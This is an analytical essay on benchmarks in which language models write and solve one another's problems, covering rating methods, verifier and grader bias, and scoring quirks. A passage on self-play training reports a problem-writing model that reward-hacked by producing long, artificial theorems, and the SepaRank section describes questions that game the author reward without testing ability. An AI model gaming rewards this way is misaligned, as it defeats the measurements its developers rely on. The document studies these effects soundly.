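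*Ratings and rankings* (2011), a study of composite indicators, explains that such weights are rates of exchange. In *MathDuels*, a model can make up for one lost point of solving with one extra point of authoring, but the weights don't make the two skills equally important. The rate also depends on the penalty, because a stronger penalty narrows the spread of the author ratings and so reduces their influence.

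Dividing each rating by its standard deviation before averaging would give the two equal influence. This works because there are only two ratings, so the single correlation between them adds equally to the influence of both. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) points out that with more components, those that correlate most with the others still contribute more to the total.

The choice hardly matters here. Rescaling moves Gemini 3 Flash ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 ahead of Qwen 3.5, but the models in each pair were already within six points of each other, and all other ranks stay the same.

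### A contestant as verifier

GPT-5.4 wrote problems, solved problems and decided disputed answers, including disputes over its own answers. Even a small bias in those decisions could affect the top of the ranking. GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 54 points as a solver, which means its odds of failing a given problem are about 27% lower. If Gemini failed 5% of its problems, the lead would amount to about seven answers.

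Xu and colleagues checked for this by repeating the verification of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4's closest rival. The two verifiers agreed on whether to keep or drop a problem 97.5% of the time. This is almost no evidence that they recognise the same problems as ill-posed, because the original verifier dropped only 11 problems in the whole experiment. If the 414 belong to the same set, a second verifier that never dropped anything would have agreed at least 97.3% of the time.

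A wrong decision of this kind can change an author's rating substantially. In the example above with λ at 0.1, replacing one problem that every model solves with a broken one that none solves would raise the author's rating by about 45 points, nearly the 46-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 as authors.

The second result is more reassuring. The two verifiers chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems they both kept. Xu and colleagues worked through the two disagreements by hand and found that each verifier had been wrong once. Each got its problem right after two more attempts and a vote. The two models compete for first place, so a strong preference for their own answers should have produced more disagreements.

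But agreement can't reveal an error that the models share. The verification procedure can't catch one either, because it starts only when a solver disagrees with the author. If an author and all eighteen solvers make the same mistake, the problem enters the test with a wrong answer key and counts as very easy. Such mistakes are presumably rare on textbook exercises and more likely on problems with a tempting wrong approach, the kind that the third writing stage encourages.

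One of the paper's own showcase problems has a wrong answer in print. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for the largest number of open sets in a connected T₀ topology on 14 points whose longest chain has three points. The printed answer is 2¹⁰ + 2⁹ + 2⁸ + 1, or 1,793. A simple construction gives far more:

- One point belongs to no open set except the whole space.
- Two other points are linked, so that any open set with the first also contains the second. That leaves three possibilities for the pair.
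- The remaining eleven points can each be in or out.

This meets all the conditions and has 3 × 2¹¹ + 1 = 6,145 open sets. The printed answer may be a mistake only in the appendix. But if it was the answer key used for grading, the fourteen models credited with solving the problem were wrong, and some of the five marked wrong may have been right.

### Entrants that resemble each other

Xu and colleagues don't test the Rasch model's assumption that there is no interaction between author and solver. Their three checks concern the writing stages, the stability of the ranking and the choice of verifier. They could test the assumption by comparing each of the matrix's 342 off-diagonal cells, which hold about thirty answers each, with the Rasch model's prediction.

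Although the diagonal is empty, any own-author advantage could still affect eight other cells, because four models entered twice. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high setting answered each other's problems. Five of the nineteen entrants are GPT models and four are Gemini models, and models from the same family may share topics, habits and mistakes. If they find each other's problems easier as a result, the GPT and Gemini author ratings are somewhat too low and their solver ratings somewhat too high. If shared blind spots make the problems harder instead, the errors are reversed.

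### Do the problems keep up with the solvers?

The evidence for the claim that newer models will keep the test hard includes 275 problems that Xu and colleagues attribute to two new models. At thirty problems each, however, two models can have written only 60, so the figure cannot support the claim as it stands. It may be a count of something else, such as answers.

The ratings partly support the claim. The two models that wrote the hardest problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, came out in February and March 2026, after the models ranked third and fourth. But Grok 4.20 and MiniMax M2.7 came out in the same two months and wrote some of the easier problems, so a new model helps only if it is also good at writing problems.

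Even the best problem-writing model is rated well below the best solvers. GPT-5.4's solver rating is 644 points above the mean difficulty of Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems, a gap at which the Rasch model predicts a 97.6% success rate. The mean understates the challenge because easy problems pull it down, while a few hard ones account for most of the separation between strong solvers. Average success rates ranged from 82.5% in discrete mathematics, the hardest of the six areas, to 92.2% in probability and statistics, the easiest.

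Across the nineteen entrants, a model that scores 100 points higher at solving scores about 39 points higher at authoring, on average. In the four pairs that differ only in effort, the authoring gain is about 50 points. Neither figure is a forecast, because both compare models of roughly the same date and the penalty may compress the author scale. But if successive generations of models followed the same pattern, solving ability would pull steadily further ahead of authoring ability, and this benchmark would also saturate, though more slowly than a fixed one.

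## The Token Games: puzzles checked by running code

*MathDuels* relied on one of its contestants to settle disputed answers. *The Token Games*, by Henniger and Poesia, doesn't need a contestant as judge, because its models write puzzles whose answers a computer can check by running code. The models compete in one-on-one duels, and the main result is a rating based on who wins.

### Programming puzzles

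A programming puzzle is a short function that returns true or false. The solver has to find an input that makes it return true. The format comes from Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues (2021), in *Programming Puzzles*, and one of their easiest examples looks like this in the notation of the duels:

```python
def mystery(x):
    return x[::-1] + "world" == "Hello world"
```

The function reverses the string x, adds "world" to the end and compares the result with "Hello world". The answer is " olleH", with a space at the front. Anyone can check an answer by running the function on it, so the puzzle needs no answer key.

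Any input that works counts as a solution, even if it differs from the intended answer. DeepSeek V3.2 once set a puzzle based on RSA, a widely used encryption method, with 233,341,700,023 as the intended answer. GPT-5.5 answered 1, which also worked.

Puzzles in this format can be extremely hard. They can express any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The 397 problems that Schuster and colleagues collected include factoring very large numbers. The format does not suit questions about images or everyday knowledge, because no simple program can check the answers.

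### Scoring a round

In each round, one model is the author and the other is the solver. The author writes a puzzle and a sample solution. It is told to make the puzzle as hard as it can, and it sees the duel's earlier puzzles and their results. The computer first runs the puzzle's function on the sample solution. If the solution passes, the solver gets the function, without the author's notes, and has one attempt.

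| Result of the round | Who scores | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own solution is wrong | Solver | 28.2% |
| The author's solution is right and the solver succeeds | Nobody | 55.6% |
| The author's solution is right and the solver fails | Author | 16.3% |

The eighteen entrants were sixteen models, two of which also entered at low reasoning effort. Every pair met six times, three times with each model writing first, which makes 918 duels. Each duel had fourteen rounds, seven with each model as author, so there were 12,852 puzzles in all, 714 per entrant. The tournament cost about $2,350.

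When a puzzle is invalid, the solver gets a point without answering. These points make up 63% of all points in the tournament, so the duels depend more on authors' mistakes than on hard puzzles.

A puzzle ruled invalid often does have a solution, but the model that wrote it gave a wrong one. DeepSeek V3.2 asked for a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117. The divisor is 1009 × 1013, and because neither 1008 nor 1012 is a multiple of five, exactly one number below 1,022,117 works. DeepSeek's answer, 123,456, was wrong, so it lost the round. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost a round in the same way with an equation that Fermat posed as a challenge in 1657. Its method was right, but it made a mistake multiplying large numbers. The models have to do this arithmetic in their written reasoning, so the validity rate partly measures how carefully they calculate.

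Solvers can also lose a point for trivial reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 worked out the intended answer to one of Gemini's puzzles but failed the round because it put the answer between backticks.

### From matches to ratings

The model with more points after fourteen rounds wins the duel, whether by one point or by ten. Henniger and Poesia turn these results into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every contestant a positive strength and sets

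probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

This is the Rasch model in log-odds form, with a second contestant in place of the item. A contestant's rating is the logarithm of its strength, scaled to the Elo units described earlier.

The model doesn't allow for draws, so each draw counts as half a win for each side. Suppose A wins three of its six duels with B, loses one and draws two. That counts as four wins to two. If A and B were the only contestants, A's strength would be twice B's, a lead of about 120 points (400 × log₁₀ 2). *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two extensions, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson, that avoid this workaround by estimating the probability of a draw. Both make draws more likely between closely matched contestants.

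With eighteen entrants, the fit has to describe 153 pairs using only 17 free numbers, since one rating is fixed. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that this reduction comes from assuming that all contestants fall into one consistent order. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, no set of ratings can reproduce the results. Such cycles could occur here because a duel combines several skills, and one opponent may exploit a weakness that another does not.

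The table shows the match ratings next to the separate skills. The last column gives the failure rate of three additional solvers that attempted the valid puzzles after the duels.

| Entrant | Match rating | Opponents' valid puzzles solved | Own puzzles invalid | Own valid puzzles that beat the opponent | Failure rate of the three additional solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1746 | 98.9% | 6.2% | 64.3% | 77% |
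| GPT-5.5 | 1445 | 97.6% | 9.7% | 42.3% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1337 | 88.2% | 3.6% | 29.8% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1311 | 85.7% | 10.5% | 37.7% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1280 | 92.0% | 4.9% | 17.8% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1238 | 88.5% | 2.4% | 13.6% | 17% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 1203 | 91.5% | 7.7% | 13.4% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1096 | 84.5% | 24.4% | 24.6% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low | 1045 | 85.5% | 17.5% | 14.9% | 18% |
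| Grok 4.20 | 1045 | 79.8% | 12.3% | 15.3% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1000 | 69.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 820 | 80.8% | 33.8% | 12.3% | 15% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 746 | 62.0% | 28.9% | 8.5% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5, low | 739 | 89.3% | 66.4% | 28.3% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 725 | 72.9% | 51.8% | 24.1% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 664 | 71.9% | 54.2% | 15.0% | 19% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 210 | 53.4% | 95.0% | 11.1% | 9% |
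| GPT-4o | 135 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 4% |

### Why a good solver can rank low

GPT-5.5 at low effort solves 89.3% of the valid puzzles it faces, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solves 69.5%. GPT-5.5's valid puzzles are also much harder. Yet Haiku is rated 261 points higher, so it should win about 82% of duels between them. The points from each model's 102 duels explain Haiku's higher rating.

| | GPT-5.5, low | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
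|---|---|---|
| Won because the opponent failed its puzzle | 68 | 13 |
| Won because the opponent's puzzle was invalid | 219 | 176 |
| Lost because its own puzzle was invalid | 474 | 23 |
| Lost because it failed the opponent's puzzle | 53 | 164 |
| Balance | −240 | +2 |

At low effort, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong solution to 474 of its own 714 puzzles. If invalid puzzles scored nothing, its balance would be +15 and Haiku's would be −151. At high effort, it got 69 of its own solutions wrong. GPT-5.5 probably writes too little at low effort to check its arithmetic, since it averaged about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) per call, compared with 8,900 at high effort and 13,900 for Haiku.

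The same pattern holds across the whole table, where every model rated below Haiku got more than a quarter of its own solutions wrong and every model rated above it got fewer than a quarter wrong. In an earlier tournament with ten models, GPT-5.2 at its default setting gave wrong solutions to 88 of its own 90 puzzles and came last, although it ranked third of the ten on Humanity's Last Exam.

Henniger and Poesia regard this as part of the test, because a good duellist should be able to predict which puzzles it can solve. That is reasonable for a contest, and it follows the Renaissance rule against setting problems one can't solve. But it makes the match rating a poor measure of reasoning ability. The share of opponents' valid puzzles that each model solves is a better way to compare how well models solve puzzles.

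### How stable the ranking is

The tournament ran each ordered pairing three times, so its results show how much luck matters. In 61% of the pairings, all three duels had the same result, and in 18% each model won at least once. Results were most consistent when the models were unequal in strength. All three results matched in 97% of GPT-4o's pairings, but in only 44% of those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, mostly because some duels were draws.

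When Henniger and Poesia resampled the results, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 kept the top two places in 97% of the samples, but the same three models formed the top three in only 61%. The places just below the top two are therefore uncertain. Resampling also can't correct for anything that affects every sample the same way, such as how heavily the scoring weights invalid puzzles.

### Agreement with human-written tests

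The match ratings have a rank correlation of 0.84 with scores on ARC-AGI (abstract pattern puzzles), 0.77 with both GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and TextQuests (text adventure games), 0.72 with SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) and 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam. Each correlation is based on 13 to 17 models, so the figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for Humanity's Last Exam runs from 0.26 to 0.91.

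Henniger and Poesia ran fifteen such tests, five for the match rating and ten for separate solver and author ratings. All fifteen results remain statistically significant under the milder of two corrections for running many tests. Five do not under the stricter Bonferroni correction, including the match rating's correlations with Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

Invalid puzzles explain some of the disagreement. GLM-5.2 is fourth of fourteen on Humanity's Last Exam but twelfth in the duels, where it got a third of its own solutions wrong. Leaving it out raises the correlation between the two from 0.69 to 0.78. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5 at low effort scores 91.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 67.2%, so those results agree with the solver column and not with the match rating.

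Good solvers also tend to be good authors. The rank correlation between the share of valid puzzles a model solves and the share of rounds it wins as author is 0.81. But an author can win a round only if its own solution is right, so its win rate partly measures solving ability. Ranking the authors by how often the three additional solvers failed their valid puzzles lowers the correlation to 0.70. Qwen3.7 Max, for instance, is the fourth-best solver but only thirteenth for the difficulty of its puzzles.

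### The independent panel

A model might win many rounds as an author because its puzzles are hard, or because something about the duels favours it. To test which, Henniger and Poesia gave the valid puzzles to GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.8 27B and Grok 4 Fast outside the duels. These three models' average failure rate on each author's puzzles has a rank correlation of 0.99 with the share of that author's valid puzzles that beat the opponent.

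This is strong evidence that some authors write harder puzzles than others. The panel was given no history and nothing depended on its results, so the differences can't come from how the duels were conducted. Only two of the three solvers are independent, since Grok 4 Fast was also a contestant, but the correlation is still 0.99 without it.

The correlation can't show whether an author's puzzles are equally hard for every solver. An author whose puzzles are unusually hard for one solver and unusually easy for another can have the same average as an author whose puzzles show no such differences. The panel's results contain an example.

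| Valid puzzles solved | GPT-5.4 Nano | Qwen3.8 27B | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| By GPT-5.5, low | 87% | 64% | 24% |
| By Claude Opus 4.8 | 75% | 76% | 49% |

GPT-5.4 Nano solves a larger share of GPT-5.5's puzzles than of Claude's, while the other two solvers solve a smaller share. With 240 and 688 puzzles in the two rows, this reversal is far too large to be chance. There is therefore a real interaction between author and solver, even though the author averages agree almost perfectly with the duels. A shared developer is one possible cause, but GPT-5.4 Nano has no such advantage on GPT-5.4's puzzles, where it solves 33% and Qwen3.8 solves 35%.

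### Do models from the same laboratory help each other?

Henniger and Poesia tested whether models from the same laboratory find each other's puzzles easier. They used a logistic regression, which here amounts to

log-odds of solving = solver effect − difficulty of the author's puzzles + δ (only if both models come from the same laboratory)

The solver and author effects keep a laboratory from looking biased merely because its models solve puzzles well or write hard ones. The estimate of δ corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.03, so the estimated odds of success are 3% higher when the solver and author come from the same laboratory. This difference is statistically indistinguishable from no effect (p = 0.87).

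The paper gives no confidence interval, but if the p-value comes from the standard test, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5. For a solver that would otherwise succeed 77% of the time, that means a success rate between 70% and 83%. The test therefore rules out a large average advantage but not one of five percentage points, which would matter between closely ranked models. The true interval is probably wider, because puzzles by the same author resemble each other, so the answers are not fully independent.

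The test also averages over laboratories. Of the 306 author-solver pairs, 46 share a laboratory, and 40 of those come from OpenAI's five models and Anthropic's five. If OpenAI's models did better on each other's puzzles and Anthropic's did worse, the two effects could cancel. Estimating a separate δ for each laboratory would reveal this, though each estimate would be less precise.

### What about a model's own puzzles?

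No model dueled itself, so the regression can't show whether models do better on puzzles they wrote themselves. The closest cases are duels between the two effort levels of the same model. Only two models entered at both levels, and they account for just four of the 46 same-laboratory combinations in the published test.

The panel includes one true diagonal cell, since Grok 4 Fast attempted its own puzzles. GPT-5.4 Nano solved 94% of GLM-5.2's puzzles, Qwen3.8 solved 87% and Grok 4 Fast solved 74%. On Grok 4 Fast's puzzles, the same three solved 94%, 90% and 92%. In log-odds, Grok 4 Fast is level with the average of the other two solvers on its own puzzles, but it trails that average on the puzzles of all seventeen other authors, typically by about 1.3 logits.

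That looks like a sizeable own-author advantage, but it is a single case, and any given author would rank first of eighteen by luck one time in eighteen. Selection also favoured Grok 4 Fast, because a puzzle it wrote counted as valid only if it had already produced a correct solution. This rule removed 206 puzzles that it might have failed again, and the other two solvers had no equivalent filter.

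Every model also attempted its own valid puzzles in a fresh session, without its notes. The models solved 90.0% of them, while their opponents had solved 77.4%. Most of this gap could arise even if models had no special familiarity with their own puzzles. The same selection applies, and weak models mostly write easy puzzles, so a model's own puzzles are rarely far beyond its ability. GPT-4o solved 90% of its own puzzles but only 20.8% of the other models' puzzles. Henniger and Poesia ran this check to confirm that the puzzles could be solved, and did not use it to estimate how much advantage models have on their own puzzles. They have published all the duels, so adding these answers to the regression would be a natural next step.

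### Authors adjust to their opponents

In the duels, each author writes new puzzles for each opponent, so solvers don't all face the same items from a given author. The prompt doesn't name the opponent, but the author sees how the earlier puzzles went, which shows how strong the opponent is.

The invalid puzzles suggest that the opponent matters. Authors got their own solutions wrong in 259 of 714 rounds against GPT-5.4, but in only 103 of 714 against GPT-4o. If the opponent made no difference, the numbers would be about 210 and 182 (they differ because no model plays itself). Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Authors facing a strong opponent probably attempt harder puzzles and make more mistakes. They may also imitate the hard puzzles the opponent has already set.

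If so, strong solvers face a harder test than weak ones, and the percentages in the table understate the difference between them. Strong solvers also receive more free points, which tends to exaggerate the difference in the match ratings. The panel's answers could settle whether strong solvers get harder puzzles, because they allow a comparison of the puzzles that one author wrote for different opponents, but the published results group the answers only by author.

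Puzzles also get harder during a duel. Solvers failed 16% of the valid puzzles in the opening round and 26% in the last. The opening puzzles are a useful control because their authors had no earlier rounds to react to. There are 918 of them, or 51 per author, which is enough for a rough check of the author effects, but each combination of author and solver has only three.

### Signature topics

Each model writes disproportionately often about certain topics. Henniger and Poesia labelled the puzzles with 3,607 topics and looked for the most overrepresented one for each model. GPT-5.5 wrote all 27 puzzles on elliptic-curve cryptography, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all eleven on lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The paper's text gives rates of 7.9 to 19 times the average for these topics, while its table gives 5.9 to 18. The table is more plausible, because with eighteen models writing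 equal numbers of puzzles, a topic that only one model uses has a rate of exactly 18 times the average.

These multiples are large, but the topics are rare. Even elliptic curves account for only 3.8% of GPT-5.5's puzzles. If every opponent failed all of them, GPT-5.5's success rate as an author would be less than four points higher than if every opponent solved them. Picking the most extreme of thousands of narrow labels also exaggerates how different the authors are. Broader habits, such as writing many puzzles about cryptography in general or quirks of Python, could matter more, but the labels are too narrow to show them.

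### Puzzles that are easy to set and hard to undo

Some calculations are much easier to do than to reverse. Cryptographers call the extreme case a one-way function, which *Hardness of Quantum Distribution Learning and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) defines as a function that a computer can evaluate quickly but no efficient method can reverse with more than a negligible chance of success. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but if they are large enough, no published method can quickly recover them from the product.

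A model can write a puzzle that it couldn't solve itself by starting from the answer. GPT-5.4 beat Grok 4.20 with a six-line puzzle function whose solution was a divisor of a very large number. The intended answer was 2¹²⁷ − 1, a well-known prime, and GPT-5.4 only had to choose the factors and multiply them. Such a win shows that the model knows a trick, but it is weak evidence that the model reasons better than its opponent.

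Puzzles built on hash functions, which turn any input into a scrambled number, are riskier for the models that write them, because computing a hash by hand is laborious. A model can avoid the computation by using an example it has memorised. GPT-5.5 based a puzzle on the first block of the Bitcoin ledger, whose hash and the number that produces it are both public. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the puzzle by remembering the number, 2,083,236,893, rather than searching for it, so the success rate in that round measured recall.

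Models also attempted their own puzzles, which gives an idea of how common the problem is. Opponents failed 431 of GPT-5.4's valid puzzles, and GPT-5.4 solved 332 of these (77%) in one fresh attempt at each. GPT-5.5 solved 93% of its own such puzzles and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 64%, so all three could solve most of the puzzles they had won with. Some of the 332 may still depend on a trick, since a model that tends to hide a particular prime may also try that prime when solving.

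Training experiments suggest that the pressure to write such puzzles could grow. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write theorems for another to prove. When the writer's reward depended only on how hard the solver found its theorems, it began to write long, artificial ones. Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems joined several alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the original problems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Adding a model that scored each theorem for clarity and relevance prevented this.

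The models that write puzzles in *The Token Games* are not trained during the duels, so the parallel is limited to the incentive. But their instructions also reward only difficulty, and a developer who trained a model to win such duels could expect a similar drift. Bailey and colleagues found that the artificial theorems gave the solver more to train on without helping it prove more of the target problems. In a test, the equivalent danger is a puzzle that most solvers fail but that doesn't show which of them is better.

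## League of LLMs and SepaRank: scoring without an answer key

*The Token Games* checks every answer by running code, so it can only use questions whose answers a program can verify. *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit by having the contestants grade one another's answers. *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) removes it without any grading. In its game, SepaRank, solvers try to predict which answer the question's author has committed to, and the author earns points when the solvers disagree.

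### Contestants as graders

Guo and colleagues used eight models from late 2024 and early 2025. In each run, every model wrote one question with a reference answer, and the other seven answered it. Every model then graded all the answers except its own, so each answer received seven grades, including one from the model that wrote the question. Five runs in mathematics and five in programming produced 280 answers and 1,960 grades per subject.

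In mathematics, graders ranked the answers. The best answer earned 6 points, the next 5, and so on (a voting method called the Borda rule). In programming, they gave marks out of 100 for correctness, speed, memory use and readability, using the question writer's criteria. The paper doesn't mention running the programs, so the graders apparently judged even correctness by reading the code. A model's score is the average of all the grades it received.

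Ranking removes two sources of unfairness, because the total number of points awarded is the same however harsh the grader is and however hard the question is. But it also means that a correct answer earns little when every other model is also correct, and that we can't tell from the mathematics scores which model wrote the harder questions.

To guard against biased grading, each model works in a separate context, no model grades itself, and several models grade each answer against the reference. At least three people also checked every question and reference answer and found none unsolvable or inconsistent.

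### A reference answer in disguise

Guo and colleagues present one question by Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of professional-level writing. In the question, the nth term of a sequence is +1 if the base-3 digits of n have an even sum and −1 if the sum is odd. The task is to find the value at s = 0 of the function obtained by dividing each term by nˢ and summing the results.

The question is much easier than it looks. Every power of 3 is odd, so the digit sum is odd exactly when n is odd, and the terms alternate between −1 and +1. The function is therefore the standard Dirichlet eta function with its sign reversed, and its value at s = 0 is −1/2. Gemini's reference answer leaves the value as an infinite sum of logarithms divided by ln 3. That sum equals −1/2, but a grader could easily miss this, so a solver that answered −1/2 risked a low rank even though its answer was better than the reference.

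Guo and colleagues report that most models failed this question. DeepSeek-R1 answered 1, which is certainly wrong. They cite this as a case of "memorization-based answering", in which a model applies a familiar method to a question that only resembles a familiar one, and they count 22 such cases among the 280 answers. On this question, though, recognising a familiar series was the quickest way to the right answer.

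### Author, solver and grader

The earlier matrices had two dimensions, author and solver. Here each grade also depends on who gave it, so the data form a three-way array. GPT-4.1's programs, for example, averaged 60.6 points from DeepSeek-R1 and 86.3 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although both graded the same programs. The simplest description of such data is

grade = overall average + solver effect + author effect + grader effect + remainder

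The table below shows the results of fitting this sum to the published programming averages. A positive author effect means that answers to that model's questions got higher marks, and a positive grader effect means that the model graded leniently.

| Model | Average grade received | Adjusted for authors and graders | Author effect | Grader effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6 | 88.7 | −1.7 | −4.6 |
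| o3-mini | 79.5 | 81.0 | +8.8 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.9 | 76.6 | +2.5 | −11.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.6 | 76.9 | −0.5 | +2.6 |
| o1 | 76.3 | 77.2 | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.2 | 67.5 | +0.1 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.2 | 59.8 | −8.7 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 55.6 | 55.2 | −6.9 | +4.7 |

The harshest and most lenient graders are about 18 points apart, and so are the authors with the lowest and highest marks. The best and worst solvers are 33 points apart, so the choice of grader can matter about half as much as the choice of solver. Averaging over graders removes most of the grader effect, but not all of it, because no model grades its own work. DeepSeek-R1 was by far the harshest grader, and it was the only model it didn't grade. After the adjustment it drops from third place to fifth, although the models in third to fifth place are less than a point apart.

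Models scored lowest on the questions written by Claude and Qwen, the two weakest solvers. Guo and colleagues conclude that writing questions and solving them are separate abilities. But the model that writes a programming question also supplies the reference solution and the marking criteria, so low marks could mean that Claude's questions were hard, that its criteria were strict, or that its instructions were unclear.

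Graders also differ in how far they spread their marks. Across the six models that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen both graded, DeepSeek-R1's averages span 37 points and Qwen's span 14. A single number for harshness doesn't capture this. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found differences in both harshness and spread when they compared nine language models with human raters of hate speech.

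Psychometricians handle graders by adding a term to the Rasch model. For answers marked simply right or wrong, the extended model is

log-odds of a "right" mark = solver's ability − item's difficulty − grader's severity

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a version for five-point ratings of summaries, which adds terms for the aspect being rated and for each step between adjacent scores.

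A model's correlation with human graders is a poor measure of its severity, because the correlation doesn't change if the model takes 200 points off every essay. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade the same 977 Brazilian practice essays. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a scale of 1,000.

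### Do graders favour their own family?

The three OpenAI models gave each other's programs an average of 79.9 points and everyone else's 70.9. Guo and colleagues report this nine-point gap as higher scoring within the family, but note that the OpenAI models may have written better programs. Their published averages show that the five graders from other companies also scored OpenAI's programs higher than the rest, 76.5 against 69.5. Favouritism could therefore account for about two points of the gap.

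The DeepSeek models show the opposite pattern. Their raw gap is only 0.8 points, but they are harsh enough as graders or weak enough as solvers that it could hide a preference. After adjusting for solver and grader effects, they gave each other 1.9 points more than predicted, compared with 0.9 for the OpenAI models. Other pairs differ from their predictions by as much as eight points, so neither figure is good evidence of favouritism.

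Newer graders seem to show little family preference when they have a complete answer key. In *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026), two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol graded nine models' answers to 255 puzzles written by people. No grader favoured its own family by as much as one point. Claude Opus 4.8 had favoured Claude models by 1.4 points when grading with an earlier, fragmentary key, perhaps because such a key leaves more to the grader's judgement. Marks for readability leave even more to judgement, and the contestants in *League of LLMs* write their own keys.

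Adding more graders won't remove errors they share. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests models as judges of computer tasks, a majority vote of the three best judges beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point, because the judges made mistakes on the same cases.

### How far the graders agree

Guo and colleagues report a "Top-k consistency" of 70.7% in mathematics, meaning that two lists of the best four models share 70.7% of their members on average. They describe this as stability across runs, but the numbers fit agreement between graders of the same question much better. When every grader leaves out its own answer, pairs of graders share on average 83.9% of their top six regardless of how they rate the answers, and the published figure is 84.0%.

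On that reading, graders who ranked at random would share 56% of their top four. Graders who agreed perfectly would share only 80%, again because they leave out different answers. Graders picked the same best answer 43% of the time, compared with 14% by chance and 75% under perfect agreement. So the graders clearly respond to something in common, but they often disagree about which answer is best.

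The published error bars are too narrow because they treat seven grades of one answer as seven independent results. Gemini's mathematics score is 5.14 ± 0.18 by that method. The score's variation across the five runs implies an error of about ± 0.49, which still leaves Gemini clearly in first place.

The programming ranking has a rank correlation of 0.93 with LiveCodeBench and 0.81 with HumanEval, two tests that do run the code. In mathematics, the correlations with MATH500 and AIME 2024 are 0.74 and 0.71. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.95. The stronger programming result suggests that reading the code was enough to put these models in roughly the right order.

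### One round of SepaRank

In SepaRank, an author writes a yes-or-no question and privately commits to one of the answers. Five other models each report a probability p that the author committed to "yes". With y = 1 for "yes" and y = 0 for "no", a solver's loss is the squared error

loss = (p − y)²

This is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. A solver minimizes its expected loss by reporting its actual estimate, such as 0.7 if it puts the chance of "yes" at 70%.

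The authoring model's reward depends on how far the solvers' probabilities spread. It is four times their variance, which keeps it between 0 and 1, according to *measuring intelligence beyond human*, arxiviq's summary of the paper.

| | Reported probability of "yes" | Loss if the commitment is "yes" | Loss if it is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Solver 2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
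| Solver 3 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Solver 4 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Solver 5 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.272 | 0.472 |

The squared distances from the average of 0.6 are 0.09, 0.09, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.112, so the author's score is 4 × 0.112 = 0.448.

The author would score the same 0.448 if it had committed to the opposite answer, because the formula uses neither the author's answer nor the correct one. The score also doesn't depend on which solvers are right, so a question that the two strongest solvers get wrong scores the same as one that the two weakest get wrong.

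### "What number am I thinking of?"

In a duel, an author could win by asking for something only it knows, such as the number it is thinking of. The SepaRank version would be "Is the number I am thinking of even?" A solver that can't know the answer does best to report 0.5, which guarantees a loss of 0.25, while reporting 0.9 would give an expected loss of 0.41. If all five solvers report 0.5, their variance is zero and the author scores nothing.

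The same argument applies to puzzles that are easy to create but hard to solve. If no model can solve one, no model should be confident in its answer, so there is no reward.

This protection depends on solvers recognizing when they don't know the answer. If three solvers report 0.5 but one guesses 0.9 and another 0.1, the author of the empty question earns 0.26, more than half the reward in the example above. The experiment included overconfident solvers such as GPT-4o mini, which favored the wrong answer 40% of the time while staying confident. Its average loss was 0.388, worse than the 0.25 it would have had by always reporting 0.5.

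The rules allow questions that split solvers without testing any ability. For example, the models played under pseudonyms, and one author asked whether the solver's name was among Carol, Mallory, Bob, Heidi and Judy. If three of five solvers are on that list and each answers truthfully about itself, the author earns 0.96, the maximum with five solvers. Another author, Erin, asked whether exactly one of two statements was true: that 2 + 2 = 5, and that Erin had committed to "no" on this question. If Erin committed to "no", the correct answer is "yes", and if Erin committed to "yes", the correct answer is "no".

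### Eleven models, ten games

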